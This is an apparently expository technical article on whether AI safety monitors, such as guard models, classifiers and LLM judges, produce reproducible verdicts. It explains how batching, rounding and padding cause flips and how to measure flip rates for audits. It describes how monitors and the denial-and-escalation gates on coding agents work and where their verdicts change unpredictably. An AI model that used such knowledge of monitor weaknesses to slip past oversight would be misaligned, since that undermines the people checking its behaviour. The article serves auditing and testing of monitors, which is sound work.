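# Can the verdicts of AI safety monitors be reproduced bit for bit?

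## What a monitor's verdict is made of, and what reproducing it can mean

Developers who deploy a language model often run a second model, called a safety monitor, to check the first model's inputs and outputs. The monitor is a classifier or language model that reads a text or transcript and outputs a final label, such as safe or unsafe. This label is the verdict, and the surrounding system acts on it, for example by withholding a reply or stopping an agent before it deletes a file.

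Even when a monitor's weights are fixed, the scores behind its verdict can differ slightly between two runs on the same text, and occasionally the label changes as a result. A computation is bit-reproducible if running it again on the same input gives the same stored numbers, down to the last bit. How closely a monitor needs to meet this standard depends on how it produces its verdict and what people want to do with that verdict.

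### Three kinds of monitor

The simplest kind of monitor is a classifier with a scoring head. Its builders take a language model and replace the final layer, which would score every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), with a small layer that scores only the classes. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) presents one with 0.8 billion parameters that checks a chatbot's reply as it streams to the user. At every token it gives a probability that the reply so far is unsafe, and it writes no text. The reply counts as unsafe once that probability reaches 0.975 at a single token, or 0.70 at two tokens in a row.

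A guard model writes very little text. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the full prompt for the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4. The prompt lists the hazard categories, quotes the conversation and ends by telling the model to write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line of its answer. A second line names any violated categories. The first output token therefore determines the verdict. Some users use that token's probability instead of the written word. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a catalogue page for an earlier version, describes treating this probability as an "unsafe" score and comparing it with a threshold.

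The last kind is the LLM judge, a general language model prompted to give a verdict, often after writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models fine-tuned to work this way. The developer supplies a written policy along with the content, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before it gives a conclusion. This reasoning takes time. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) counts n + 1 sequential passes through the model for a judge that writes a chain of n tokens, compared with one pass for a classifier. Two runs can diverge at any of these passes.

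Real systems combine these kinds of verdict. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for a coding agent that first outputs a single token, yes to block or no to allow. The same model runs again, with written reasoning, only if the first output is yes.

### One call, step by step

Before a chatbot's reply reaches a guard model, software inserts it into a prompt template, and a tokenizer turns the result into a list of integers. The same text, template and tokenizer always give the same integers. Tokenization can also discard text. For example, the sample code for NeuralTrust's *prompt-guard-oss-small*, a classifier for attacks on prompts, cuts its input at 512 tokens, so anything after that cannot affect the score.

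The server then places the request in a batch, a set of requests that it computes together. The size of the batch changes with load. (In the literature on judges, "batch" can also mean several items in one prompt, which changes the input itself. *Judged in Company* (2026) reports that regrouping the comments changed 6.7% to 8.7% of decisions in a moderation system that graded 16 comments per prompt.) The chip runs the work as a long series of kernels, small programs that each perform one operation, such as a matrix multiplication.

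*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) divides inference into two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, the model processes all the input tokens in parallel and stores intermediate results. Prefill ends in logits, the raw scores for each possible token or class before the software turns them into probabilities. A classifier with a scoring head stops here, but a guard model or judge has to choose a token. Under greedy decoding, it always takes the one with the highest logit. In decode, the model appends that token, computes new logits using the stored results, and chooses again. A guard model takes a handful of these steps, while a judge takes perhaps hundreds.

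A parser then turns the text into a label, using rules that vary between monitors. The parser in Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* flags any output that contains "unsafe" and passes everything else, so a garbled answer counts as safe. For a judge with longer output, *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) describes a parser that looks first for a quoted value of a verdict field, failing that for the last well-formed object that contains one, and finally for exactly one verdict name in the free text. If all three searches fail, the parser assigns the label "ambiguous".

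Monitors that return a score compare it with a threshold at this point. The application then picks the action. With HaloGuard, it may cut off the stream, replace the rest of the reply, or let the reply finish and send it to a reviewer. Anthropic's coding agent receives a denial as an ordinary message and looks for a safer route. After three denials in a row, or twenty in total, the system stops the agent and calls in a human.

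### Levels of agreement

Two runs of the same call can agree at four levels: logit bits, output text, label and action. Agreement at one level carries over to the next if a fixed rule connects them. If the logits are identical at every step, greedy decoding yields identical text, provided the software always breaks exact ties the same way. Identical text yields an identical label because the parser is ordinary code. An identical label yields an identical action if the application is in the same state. In Anthropic's system, for example, the third consecutive denial has a different effect from the second, although the label is the same.

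The reverse implications do not hold. An application that sends both "unsafe" and "ambiguous" cases to a human reviewer takes the same action on two different labels. Mozilla.ai's parser gives the same label to two Llama Guard outputs that name different hazard categories. And greedy decoding outputs "safe" whether that token's logit leads by 3.0 or by 2.9, so different logits can produce identical text.

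In practice, labels often stay the same when the probabilities behind them change. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) includes a stability check of Jev, a hosted judge that returns probabilities. Over five passes on the same day, about 3% of the items in a chemistry grading set changed verdict at least once, but only 4.2% to 35.8% of items had identical probabilities in all five passes, depending on how the prompt framed the question. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, found the same pattern in 180 small text classifiers that they trained themselves. Serving settings that changed almost no labels still shifted class probabilities by tens of percentage points.

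When a monitor applies a threshold to a score, the score replaces the output text in the chain, so identical text does not guarantee the same verdict. Suppose a guard model blocks everything with an "unsafe" probability above 0.30. If the probability is 0.29 in one run and 0.31 in the next, the model writes "safe" both times, but the monitor blocks only the second.

### Again, under load, or years later

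Reproducing a monitor's verdict can mean different things. The weakest requirement is getting the same result from an immediate rerun on the same machine, with the same software and the same batch. A stronger one is getting the same result while the server handles other traffic. The strongest is getting the same result on other hardware, or years later, when the original chips and software versions may be hard to find.

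Much confusion about "deterministic" models comes from taking evidence for one of these demands as evidence for another. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that a server's forward pass can be deterministic while its results are nondeterministic for its users. The server returns the same bits for the same batch, but a user can't control which other requests share that batch.

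Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested the first demand on two common inference engines. When the chip model, software versions, number format and division of work between chips were fixed, reruns gave identical bits, even on different physical cards of the same model. The exception was a kernel for compressed weights that adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. Changing the batch size often broke the match. Qi and colleagues also found reruns that differed on an NVIDIA H100, where one prompt, run alone with the default attention kernel, produced more than one output. So even immediate reruns need to be tested on the actual serving stack, meaning the chips, drivers, kernels, inference engine and settings that run the model.

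The chipmaker NVIDIA draws a similar distinction for a single operation, summing a list. Its library lets programmers choose between no guarantee, identical results on repeated runs on one GPU, and identical results across different GPUs. The strictest setting takes 20% to 30% longer on large inputs. The one-GPU guarantee holds only while the input and the way the kernel is launched stay the same.

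Moving a whole model to different hardware usually means changing the software and number format too. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared models on NVIDIA chips with the same models on Apple chips, using a different framework and 16-bit format on each. Under greedy decoding, the two set-ups agreed in 93.6% of 125 conditions. Where they disagreed, the top two candidates were nearly tied and each set-up chose a different one.

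### How rounding lets the order of addition matter

Other people's requests can affect a verdict because computers round numbers. In floating-point arithmetic, the computer rounds after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c), even though the two are equal in exact arithmetic.

The effect is easy to see in bf16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. It stores seven bits of fraction, which leaves 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. From 256 to 512 the spacing is therefore 2, and the available numbers are 256, 258, 260 and so on. Now add 1 to 256. The exact answer, 257, lies halfway between two available numbers, and the standard rule for ties picks 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two ones first gives a different total:

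(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

A model's matrix multiplications, attention and normalization all involve long sums. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the order in which the kernels for these operations add terms depends partly on batch size.

The example exaggerates the effect because chips usually, as Cankaya describes, accumulate a sum in the 32-bit format FP32 and convert only the total to bf16. Near 256, neighbouring FP32 values are about 0.00003 apart, so both orders above would give 258. Sums of thousands of terms still differ in their last FP32 digits, but many of these differences disappear in the conversion. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran the same sequences alone and in a batch of 32. In about half of the cases, the gap between the two leading logits was identical in bf16.

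The wider format does not solve the problem, because the total is still rounded to bf16. If one order of addition gives 256.99997 and the other gives 257.00003, the totals round to 256 and 258. A negligible difference has become a full bf16 step, and the next layer of the model computes with it. For logits between 16 and 32, a step is 0.125. Qi and colleagues found such a case at the 280th token of an output, where a logit moved from 24.625 to 24.5, two candidate tokens swapped places, and the rest of the text diverged. A change that small matters only when the margin (the gap between the two leading candidates, or between a score and its threshold) is also small.

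### What temperature zero does

Language models normally choose each token at random, with the probability of token i proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where z is the vector of logits and T is the temperature. Lowering T gives the most likely token a larger share of the probability, and requesting a temperature of zero means greedy decoding, which always selects the token with the highest logit. This removes the deliberate randomness of sampling but doesn't correct rounding errors in the logits. If rounding changes which logit is highest, greedy decoding selects a different token.

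Even people who study monitors commonly assume that greedy decoding makes verdicts reproducible. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) ran its guard classifiers on a cluster with several generations of NVIDIA chips and treats the choice of chip as irrelevant, on the grounds that decoding is greedy and the verdict depends only on the input. The verdicts may well have been the same on every chip, but greedy decoding does not guarantee that.

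*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how setting the temperature to zero affects the consistency of two hosted judges. Between repeated trials on the same questions, GPT-4o-mini's flip rate fell from 13.3% at temperature 1 to 2.8% at temperature zero, while GPT-4.1-mini's fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%. The study tentatively attributes the remaining flips to rounding and batching on the provider's side, which outsiders cannot inspect. Long outputs are particularly likely to change. In *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), having a small model process four tokens per pass instead of one, a common way to speed up decoding, changed 90 of 150 greedy outputs of 128 tokens. A guard model whose first token determines its verdict has far fewer chances to produce a different result.

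Temperature zero is not always available. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) notes that the hosted model Kimi K2.6 rejects such requests. It is also not strictly necessary, because sampling takes its random numbers from a generator that starts from a known seed. *CoRun* (2026) sampled at temperature 0.6 with a fixed seed and ran 32 prompts on each of three models, first alone and then in a batch of 32. It also held the shape of the computation fixed, and every token and recorded probability matched. Deliberate randomness is thus the easier part to reproduce, provided that somebody records the seed and controls the arithmetic.

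Incident audits and regression tests both require knowing why a monitor's verdict changed. In an incident audit, investigators rerun the monitor on a particular text to learn why it passed or blocked it. They need to know whether tampering, a changed model or just a busier server caused a different verdict. In a regression test, developers run a fixed set of cases before and after they change the monitor, and must separate the verdicts their change altered from those that would have flipped anyway.

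## Measuring how often a monitor contradicts itself

To tell whether a changed verdict is suspicious, an investigator needs to know how often the monitor's verdict changes when its input stays the same. The investigator can measure this by running the monitor repeatedly on the same inputs and counting the changes. Researchers who have done this with LLM judges report rates from about one verdict in a thousand to more than one in ten. The rates differ partly because the researchers repeated different things and counted changes differently.

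### How to run the test

The tester starts by freezing the input. For a self-hosted monitor, this means saving the tokenizer's output, which already reflects the prompt template and any truncation. For a hosted monitor, the tester can usually save only the full request, including the temperature, the output limit and the seed if the provider accepts one. The request must not contain anything that changes between runs, such as the current time.

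Next, the tester repeats each call under different loads. On a self-hosted server, each input should run alone, then in batches of several sizes, then amid a replay of real traffic. Ten reruns on an idle server may only repeat the same computation, because the same batch usually gives the same bits. *Aynaz* (2026), which presents an offline tool for explaining words and figures in documents, shows that such reruns can mislead. Its LLM judge gave identical verdicts on all 120 shared cases in three runs under one server configuration. When the inference servers moved from two GPUs to one, 24 of 131 verdicts changed, although the judged answers were byte-for-byte identical.

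With a hosted monitor, the tester can't set the batch size but can spread the repeats over busy and quiet hours. The provider may also cache answers and return a stored one instead of running the model again. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, took no steps to prevent this and therefore treats the measured flip rates as lower bounds, but suggests adding a meaningless string to each prompt so that no stored answer matches.

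However, the string itself can change verdicts. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a Meta study of nine language models used as judges, tested this with random 64-character strings and an instruction to ignore them. For safe-or-unsafe verdicts on the AEGIS dataset, the rate of change was 9.0% over ten identical repeats and 15.1% when each repeat had a different string. If the tester controls the cache, turning it off is a better solution.

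For every call, the tester saves the raw output, the score, the label, the load and any error message, then counts changes at each level separately. The counts can differ widely. Of the 24 verdicts that changed in *Aynaz*, 17 differed in overall score, always by one point, but only two differed on whether the answer had explained the right sense of the word. It also helps to count changes from "unsafe" to "safe" separately from the reverse, because the first kind lets harmful text through and the second blocks harmless text.

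### Three ways to count flips

Suppose ten runs on one item give "safe" eight times and "unsafe" twice. Ayyagari measures the share of pairs of runs that disagree. Ten runs form 45 pairs, and 8 × 2 = 16 of them disagree, so the item's flip rate is 36%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* measures the share of runs outside the majority, which is 20%. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, counts the item as flipped if any run differs from the others.

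| Split of ten runs | Pairs that disagree | Runs outside the majority | Any change at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 0% | 0% | no |
| 9 to 1 | 20% | 10% | yes |
| 8 to 2 | 36% | 20% | yes |
| 5 to 5 | 56% | 50% | yes |

The first measure is the most useful for replay because, averaged over all items, it estimates the share of verdicts that would change if an auditor reran the monitor once. The last measure grows with the number of runs, because each extra run is another chance to see a change. Two studies can therefore be compared on it only if they used the same number of runs.

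The choice of measure makes a large difference. In one of Ayyagari's experiments, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 5,000 pairs of answers ten times each. The verdict changed at least once for 12.5% of the pairs. For those pairs, two runs disagreed 39.6% of the time. Multiplying the two percentages gives a disagreement rate of 4.9% between two runs across all 5,000 pairs. The same data could therefore be reported as 12.5% or 4.9% instability.

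### Separating the monitor from the model it watches

Many safety evaluations repeat the whole process, so the watched model writes a new reply and the monitor judges that reply. If the label changes, the monitor may have responded correctly to a different text. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), the watched models used greedy decoding on a fixed set of prompts, yet only 12% to 58% of replies repeated byte for byte. The judge's verdict on whether the model had refused changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases, a range that combines the effect of changed replies with any inconsistency in the judge.

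To test the monitor alone, the tester saves one set of replies from the watched model and has the monitor judge them repeatedly. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared this with regenerating the replies. Its judge was repeatable on saved text, but when the watched models ran a second time, at most one reply in 100 matched the first run. This changed the conclusions, with a retrained model giving 3.0 percentage points more unsafe replies than the baseline in one run and 5.5 points fewer in the other.

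Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models, and each model answered every prompt five times with greedy decoding. Claude 3.5 Haiku, acting as judge, labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. To separate inconsistency in the judge from variation in the replies, Larsen then picked out the prompts for which two of the models had each given five replies that were identical byte for byte, treating each model separately. Any disagreement among the labels for those replies had to come from the judge.

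Among prompts whose replies were identical, the judge gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 with Llama 3.1 8B and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5 7B. At least nine of the 81 label changes that Larsen counted for Qwen under greedy decoding were therefore due to the judge. The number may be higher, because the check leaves out prompts whose replies differed.

The judge ran at the provider's default temperature of 1.0, so deliberate sampling may explain all ten cases, and the result is not a test of numerical noise. It shows that a judge's flip rate depends on the texts it judges, since the same judge at the same temperature had a flip rate of 0.2% on one model's replies and 5.8% on the other's.

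### Parsing errors that look like flips

A label can also change because the parser misreads an output or finds no verdict in it. In a pilot, Ayyagari asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to explain its choice in free text and then state a verdict. About 24% of the outputs could not be parsed, many because they hit the 4,096-token limit before reaching the verdict. Ayyagari then had the provider's software enforce a fixed output format with a verdict field, and the failures almost disappeared. A forced format can affect a model's judgments, so a test should use the same format as the deployed monitor.

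Failures like these become false flips if the software gives them a default label. The script in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* counted a failed call to the judge as "safe" and did not save the number of failures. If a call fails in one run and succeeds in the next, such a script can record a change from "safe" to "unsafe" even though the judge gave only one verdict. Judges may also decline to answer. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) found that some models, particularly Llama 3.3 70B, occasionally refused to assess harmful text.

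A simple parser can misread even a complete output. Larsen's parser takes the first label word that appears, in upper or lower case. It would count "The assistant did not refuse, so COMPLY" as a refusal and a bare "COMPLY" as compliance, so a change in wording would be recorded as a flip even though the verdict was the same.

Saving the raw output lets the tester check for all of this. The tester should record "no verdict" as a separate result, report flip rates with and without those cases, and read the outputs behind a sample of the flips. If the outputs agree in meaning and only the labels differ, the parser caused the flip.

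### Repeated runs of LLM judges

Ayyagari ran the largest of these tests. Four judges, all running on the same Google cloud platform, chose the better of two saved answers to a prompt. Each judge repeated each comparison ten times at temperature zero, with its model version fixed. The figures below are the average share of pairs of runs that disagreed, for two common sets of prompts.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
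|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

Pinning the version and setting the temperature to zero thus left very different amounts of variation, even on the same platform. The experiment did not identify the causes. The rates also depend on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a flip rate of 2.9% in a pilot with 80 prompts, where it compared the answers of two related Gemini models. That was about twenty times its rate on the full Arena-Hard set. The full test compared ten models with an old version of GPT-4 and used the enforced output format, and either difference might explain the lower rate. A team that takes a monitor's flip rate from someone else's test could easily be wrong by a similar factor.

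Totals were much steadier than single verdicts because changes in opposite directions largely cancel out over hundreds of prompts. In all ten reruns with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, the same models made up the top one, top three and top five, and no model switched between beating the GPT-4 baseline overall and losing to it. Two nearly tied models in the middle of the ranking did swap places in four of the ten runs. But with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, the top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of all pairs of runs.

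Safety studies often report stability in aggregate. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a test of how models handle risky conversations with images, ran its judge three times on identical outputs and found very little variation in the average safety scores. This supports the benchmark's averages, but an auditor who has to reproduce a single verdict needs to know how often verdicts on individual items change between runs.

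Temperature accounts for much of the variation, but evidence on how much remains without it is limited. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that flip rates dropped at temperature zero, but that result comes from only 29 questions, with ten trials each at that setting, and the study chose pairs of answers that were close in quality. GPT-4.1-mini, the less stable of its two judges, still gave mixed verdicts on seven questions at temperature zero and split evenly on one of them.

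Another weakness is that the study randomized the order of the two answers from trial to trial. If the order also varied in the temperature-zero runs, which repeated the same comparison, the judge did not receive the same input each time. Some of the remaining flips could then come from a preference for the first or second position, which the study found on most questions for both judges.

### Repeated runs on safety verdicts

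Most repeated-run studies of judges, including these two, concern answer quality, so there is less evidence on safety verdicts. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that language models acting as safety evaluators can be inconsistent when they repeat the same task.

*Jagged Judges* reports how often nine recent models changed their verdicts over ten identical repeats. Averaged over six datasets, some of them on subjects other than safety, such as political bias and detecting AI-written text, the rate of change ranged from 1.1% for Claude 4.6 Opus to 11.7% for Grok 4.1 Reasoning. On three datasets with two-way safety verdicts, the average rates across the models were 3.2%, 6.4% and 9.0%. These rates are probably higher than those on ordinary traffic, because the researchers chose borderline items for most of the datasets. Models that don't accept a temperature setting ran at their defaults, so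 the figures include some deliberate randomness.

Biskupski and Kleber found more stability on less selective material. They ran 12 general models at temperature zero, five times with each of three prompts, on 534 items that mostly concerned harmful or unwanted content. The lowest agreement for any combination of model and prompt was 95.54%. Smaller models such as Gemma 2 9B were more consistent than GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B. However, consistency is not evidence of accuracy. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tested two small judge models on answer quality. The one that more often gave the same score in all three repeats agreed less with human raters.

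There is less evidence for dedicated guard models. Biskupski and Kleber included Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, but measured only how often they were correct and did not repeat the runs. The closest test is in *BELLS-O* (2026), which ran most of its content-moderation systems five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, had a mean detection rate of 74.1% on inputs, varying by 0.1 points between repetitions, and 69.9% on outputs, with no visible variation. However, a detection rate can stay the same while individual verdicts change, if the changes cancel out.

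No published study appears to report how often a dedicated guard model's verdict flips on fixed text as the server's load changes. Guard models may well flip less often than judges because they write so little text, but anyone relying on that should measure it.

### What happens when only the batch changes

The most direct evidence on load comes from monitored models, not monitors. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether batching changes a model's decision to refuse a harmful request. It ran each prompt with greedy decoding at batch sizes from 1 to 32, and compared safety prompts with ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions to see whether batching affects safety decisions in particular or all outputs equally. The same design would work for a monitor's verdicts.

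In the first study, which used three models of one to three billion parameters, automatic scoring found changed labels in 0.51% of safety cases and 0.14% of capability cases. A reviewer then read 63 candidate flips and accepted only 17 as real changes in behaviour. The rest were scoring errors, such as cases where a model refused both times in different words. Kadadekar estimates the corrected safety rate at about 0.16%. (Multiplying 0.51% by 17/63 gives 0.14%, so the estimate probably starts from a slightly different count.) With either figure, the difference between safety and capability cases nearly disappears. No second reviewer checked the judgements behind the correction.

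A larger study of 15 models found no general tendency for batching to affect safety more than capability. Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels, with 159 changes towards refusal and 81 towards compliance. Safety flip rates ranged from zero to 2.39% across models. The best predictor of a model's flip rate was how often batching changed its output text at all (correlation 0.91). If the same holds for monitors, counting changed outputs could show which ones need closer testing.

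Kadadekar also tested whether the content of the other requests in a batch matters. The experiment found no overall effect, but it could detect only effects of 4.7 percentage points or more, and Kadadekar could confirm in only 22.1% of cases that requests had shared a batch. Of the 31 changes between safe and unsafe behaviour, 28 were from safe to unsafe, a pattern that deserves a larger test.

The last study reran 55 of the candidate flips on an NVIDIA H100 with vLLM, a widely used inference engine. In the standard mode, 22 labels and 25 output texts changed. No label or text changed in vLLM's batch-invariant mode, which produces the same bits for a request regardless of the size and contents of its batch. This is strong evidence that batch-dependent arithmetic caused these particular flips. The rate of 22 in 55 can't be used to estimate how often labels flip on ordinary prompts, because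 Kadadekar selected these cases for having flipped before.

### How many items a test needs

Flip rates of a fraction of a percent require large samples. Suppose that a share p of all items would flip between two test conditions, and the tester compares n independent items. The probability of seeing no flips is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

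(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If a test of n items finds no flips, the tester can be 95% confident that the true flip rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 items, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. The judge in *Aynaz* never changed its verdict on 120 cases, which is compatible with a rate of up to 2.5%. A monitor with a flip rate of 0.13%, like Claude Haiku 4.5 on Arena-Hard, would show no flips in a test of 1,000 items about 27% of the time.

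The bound rises to about 4.7/n if the test finds one flip and 6.3/n if it finds two. Larsen's experiment found one mixed case among 643 Llama prompts, which gives an upper bound of 0.74%, several times the observed rate of 0.16%.

The items have to be independent. Running 300 items ten times does not replace running 3,000 different items, and neither does running a set full of near-duplicates. Extra runs help find items whose verdicts flip only occasionally. If a monitor labels a text "unsafe" in 10% of independent runs, two runs will disagree 18% of the time, while ten runs will show at least one disagreement 65% of the time. A sensible plan is to run a large sample twice, under different loads, and then repeat a smaller set many more times.

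The sample also determines what the bound applies to. A random sample of the monitor's real traffic gives the rate operators will see in service. A tester will find flips sooner with borderline texts, but their flip rate will be too high for traffic as a whole, so the tester should report the two rates separately. The bound also covers only the loads and serving stack in the test, so three thousand matching verdicts on an idle server are weak evidence of how the same server will behave at its busiest hour.

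## Finding what changes the numbers

When a monitor gives the same text a different score, the cause may be other traffic on the server, the contents of the server's cache, the software, the chip, or an unnoticed difference in the input. A tester can usually identify the cause by changing one condition at a time and comparing the logits. It helps to know beforehand which conditions can change the arithmetic, and by how much.

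### Random timing or a different sum

The common explanation is timing. A graphics chip (GPU) divides a long sum among many parallel threads, which finish in an unpredictable order. If the chip added each partial result as it arrived, the order of addition would vary from run to run, and rounding would then produce different totals.

Thinking Machines Lab calls this the "concurrency + floating point" hypothesis. In September 2025 the lab described a short test whose result the hypothesis cannot explain. The test multiplies two random 2,048 by 2,048 matrices in bf16 on a GPU, repeats the multiplication 1,000 times and compares every result with the first. The results always match bit for bit, although the chip works in parallel and rounds throughout.

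They match because most kernels fix in advance which thread adds which numbers and how the partial results are combined. Kernels that use atomic additions are the exception, because they let many threads add to the same memory location in whatever order the threads arrive. According to *LLM-42*, the kernels in a language model's forward pass avoid atomic additions when summing. Their order of addition varies with the batch size, not with timing.

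This is the lab's diagnosis. It matters for replay because the batch size is a single number that is easy to record, whereas the order in which thousands of threads finished is impractical to record.

### One multiplication, split two ways

Every output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of products. For example, the input row (16, 1, 1, −16) and the weight column (16, 1, 1, 16) give the products 256, 1, 1 and −256, whose exact sum is 2. To make the rounding visible, suppose the chip rounds to bf16 after each addition.

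On a busy server, the batch contains many rows, so there are enough outputs to occupy the whole chip. The kernel can leave each sum to one group of threads, which adds from left to right:

((256 + 1) + 1) − 256 = (256 + 1) − 256 = 256 − 256 = 0

If the request runs alone, there is only one row, and this method would leave much of the chip idle. The software may therefore select a kernel that cuts each sum in half, computes the halves in parallel and then adds them:

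(256 + 1) + (1 − 256) = 256 − 255 = 1

Both answers are wrong, but each repeats exactly as long as the batch size stays the same. Replacing 16 with 4,096 in the row and the column gives the same two answers in FP32. In real layers, the sums have thousands of terms and the discrepancies are usually far smaller.

*CoRun* describes the same choice in terms of tiles, the blocks into which a kernel divides its matrices. Libraries adapt the tiles to the shape of the input, so the number of rows in the batch affects the order of addition within each row. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) add in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that the classic version of the splitting method merges its parts with atomic additions. The order of these additions doesn't change the total when there are two parts, since a + b equals b + a even after rounding, but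 with three or more the total again depends on timing.

Software above the kernels also changes the shape of the computation. According to *Vosti* (2026), an inference engine may cut a long prompt into chunks, check several guessed tokens in one pass, or discard part of a stored prefix and compute it again. A kernel that adds in a fixed order does not ensure identical results if the engine gives it different inputs.

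### Which conditions have to match

Cankaya's reruns matched bit for bit when the chip model, software, number format and division of work were fixed. The tests, from June 2026, used unmodified vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, with prompts that were typically 10,000 tokens long. They compared log-probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities) and, where the engine exposed them, the model's internal values. When testing decoding across different conditions, Cankaya fed the same tokens to both runs so that one changed token could not make the rest of the text differ.

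The exception depended on which kernel handled weights compressed to integers. Qwen 3 8B, compressed with a method called GPTQ, gave identical results with the Marlin kernel. When Cankaya turned Marlin off, vLLM fell back to a kernel that uses atomic additions, and repeated runs diverged. To predict whether a monitor's results will repeat, a tester therefore has to know both whether its weights are compressed and which kernel handles them.

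Changing the batch size usually changed the results, but not always. In prefill, the differences disappeared as the input grew, and above about 4,000 tokens every batch size gave the same bits. A prefill multiplication has as many rows as the batch size times the sequence length, so a long input fills the chip at any batch size, and switching kernels would bring no benefit. In decode, neighbouring batch sizes such as 4 and 5 sometimes gave identical results, though less often as the sequence grew.

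A monitor built as a classifier with a scoring head runs only prefill, so changes in load may affect its verdict on a long agent transcript less than its verdict on a short chat message. The 4,000-token mark comes from Cankaya's models and kernels, so operators would need to measure it on their own systems.

The content of the other requests in the batch had no effect in any of Cankaya's experiments. The order of addition can change with the number and lengths of the requests, which determine the shapes of the matrices, but not with the words in them. An investigator can therefore recreate a batch for testing without other users' private messages, as long as no operation in the model combines values from different requests.

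Cankaya also varied the software and the number of chips. The results were the same whether the model's layers were on one, two or four chips, with each layer kept whole on a single chip. Updating CUDA, NVIDIA's programming toolkit, from version 12.8 to 12.9 on an A100 also left the results unchanged. Between versions 11.8 and 12.1, however, the model's internal values changed by 1% to 5%. A CUDA update may therefore change the arithmetic or leave it exactly the same, and the only way to find out is to test it.

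The number format and compression method had the largest effects, followed by the attention implementation and the chip model. Batch size and the splitting of individual layers between chips had smaller effects. The differences roughly added up, which helps with diagnosis. If two runs differ for three reasons, removing one of them should bring the logits closer together, even though they still won't match.

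### What happens to a classifier's labels

Cankaya measured numbers inside language models, but not how often a verdict changes. Kasa and colleagues studied that for classifiers in October 2026. They trained their 180 models on five public datasets, including film reviews and news topics, then varied the serving conditions while keeping each model and its texts fixed. They excluded 22 models that barely beat random guessing, because a model that always gives the same answer looks perfectly stable.

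The study covered four types of model. One, a BERT model with a scoring head, resembles a monitor that outputs only class scores. Two others predict a label word, much as a guard model predicts "safe" or "unsafe". Few safety monitors work like the last type, which the study calls fully generative. It calculates how probable the whole text would be under each class and picks the class with the highest result.

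Repeating a call under identical conditions always gave identical bits, so every difference below comes from the condition that the researchers changed.

| What changed | Average share of labels changed | Highest share in any comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of padding | 10.3% | 67.1% |
| Number format | 1.6% | 40.4% |
| From a 32-bit GPU service to an 8-bit CPU service | 1.5% | 38.6% |
| Batch size | 0.02% | 5.2% |
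| Order of the texts | almost 0 | 0.1% |
| Row of the text within the batch | 0 | 0 |
| Content of the other texts, at fixed shape | 0 | 0 |

The batch-size row combines results from more than one number format. In 32-bit arithmetic, altering the batch's shape changed no label in 226,104 comparisons and moved probabilities by less than 0.001 percentage points. In bf16, the same kind of change moved one probability by 56.7 percentage points.

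That largest shift did not change the label. The label changes in bf16 clustered where the two leading classes were close, which is consistent with a bound the researchers prove on how far a label's lead can protect it from changing. Switching from 32-bit arithmetic to bf16 changed 3.1% of threshold-based actions, a higher rate than for the labels themselves.

Long texts made the fully generative models less stable. The researchers cut 256 film reviews to lengths between 32 and 256 tokens and ran each in batches of 1 and 32. In bf16, the number of labels that differed between the two batch sizes rose from 2 at the shortest length to 7 at the longest. This happened because these models add up a score for every token, so rounding errors accumulate. A model that reads its verdict from a single position does not accumulate errors in this way.

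**Padding.** The biggest effect came from padding, not rounding error. A batch has to be rectangular, so the server fills short texts up to a common length with padding tokens that the model should ignore. In the study's GPT-2 models, the padding went on the left, and each token's position number came from its column. A five-token text occupied positions 3 to 7 when padded to eight columns, and positions 7 to 11 when padded to twelve. GPT-2 adds a different learned vector at each position, so changing the padding changed the model's input even though the text was the same.

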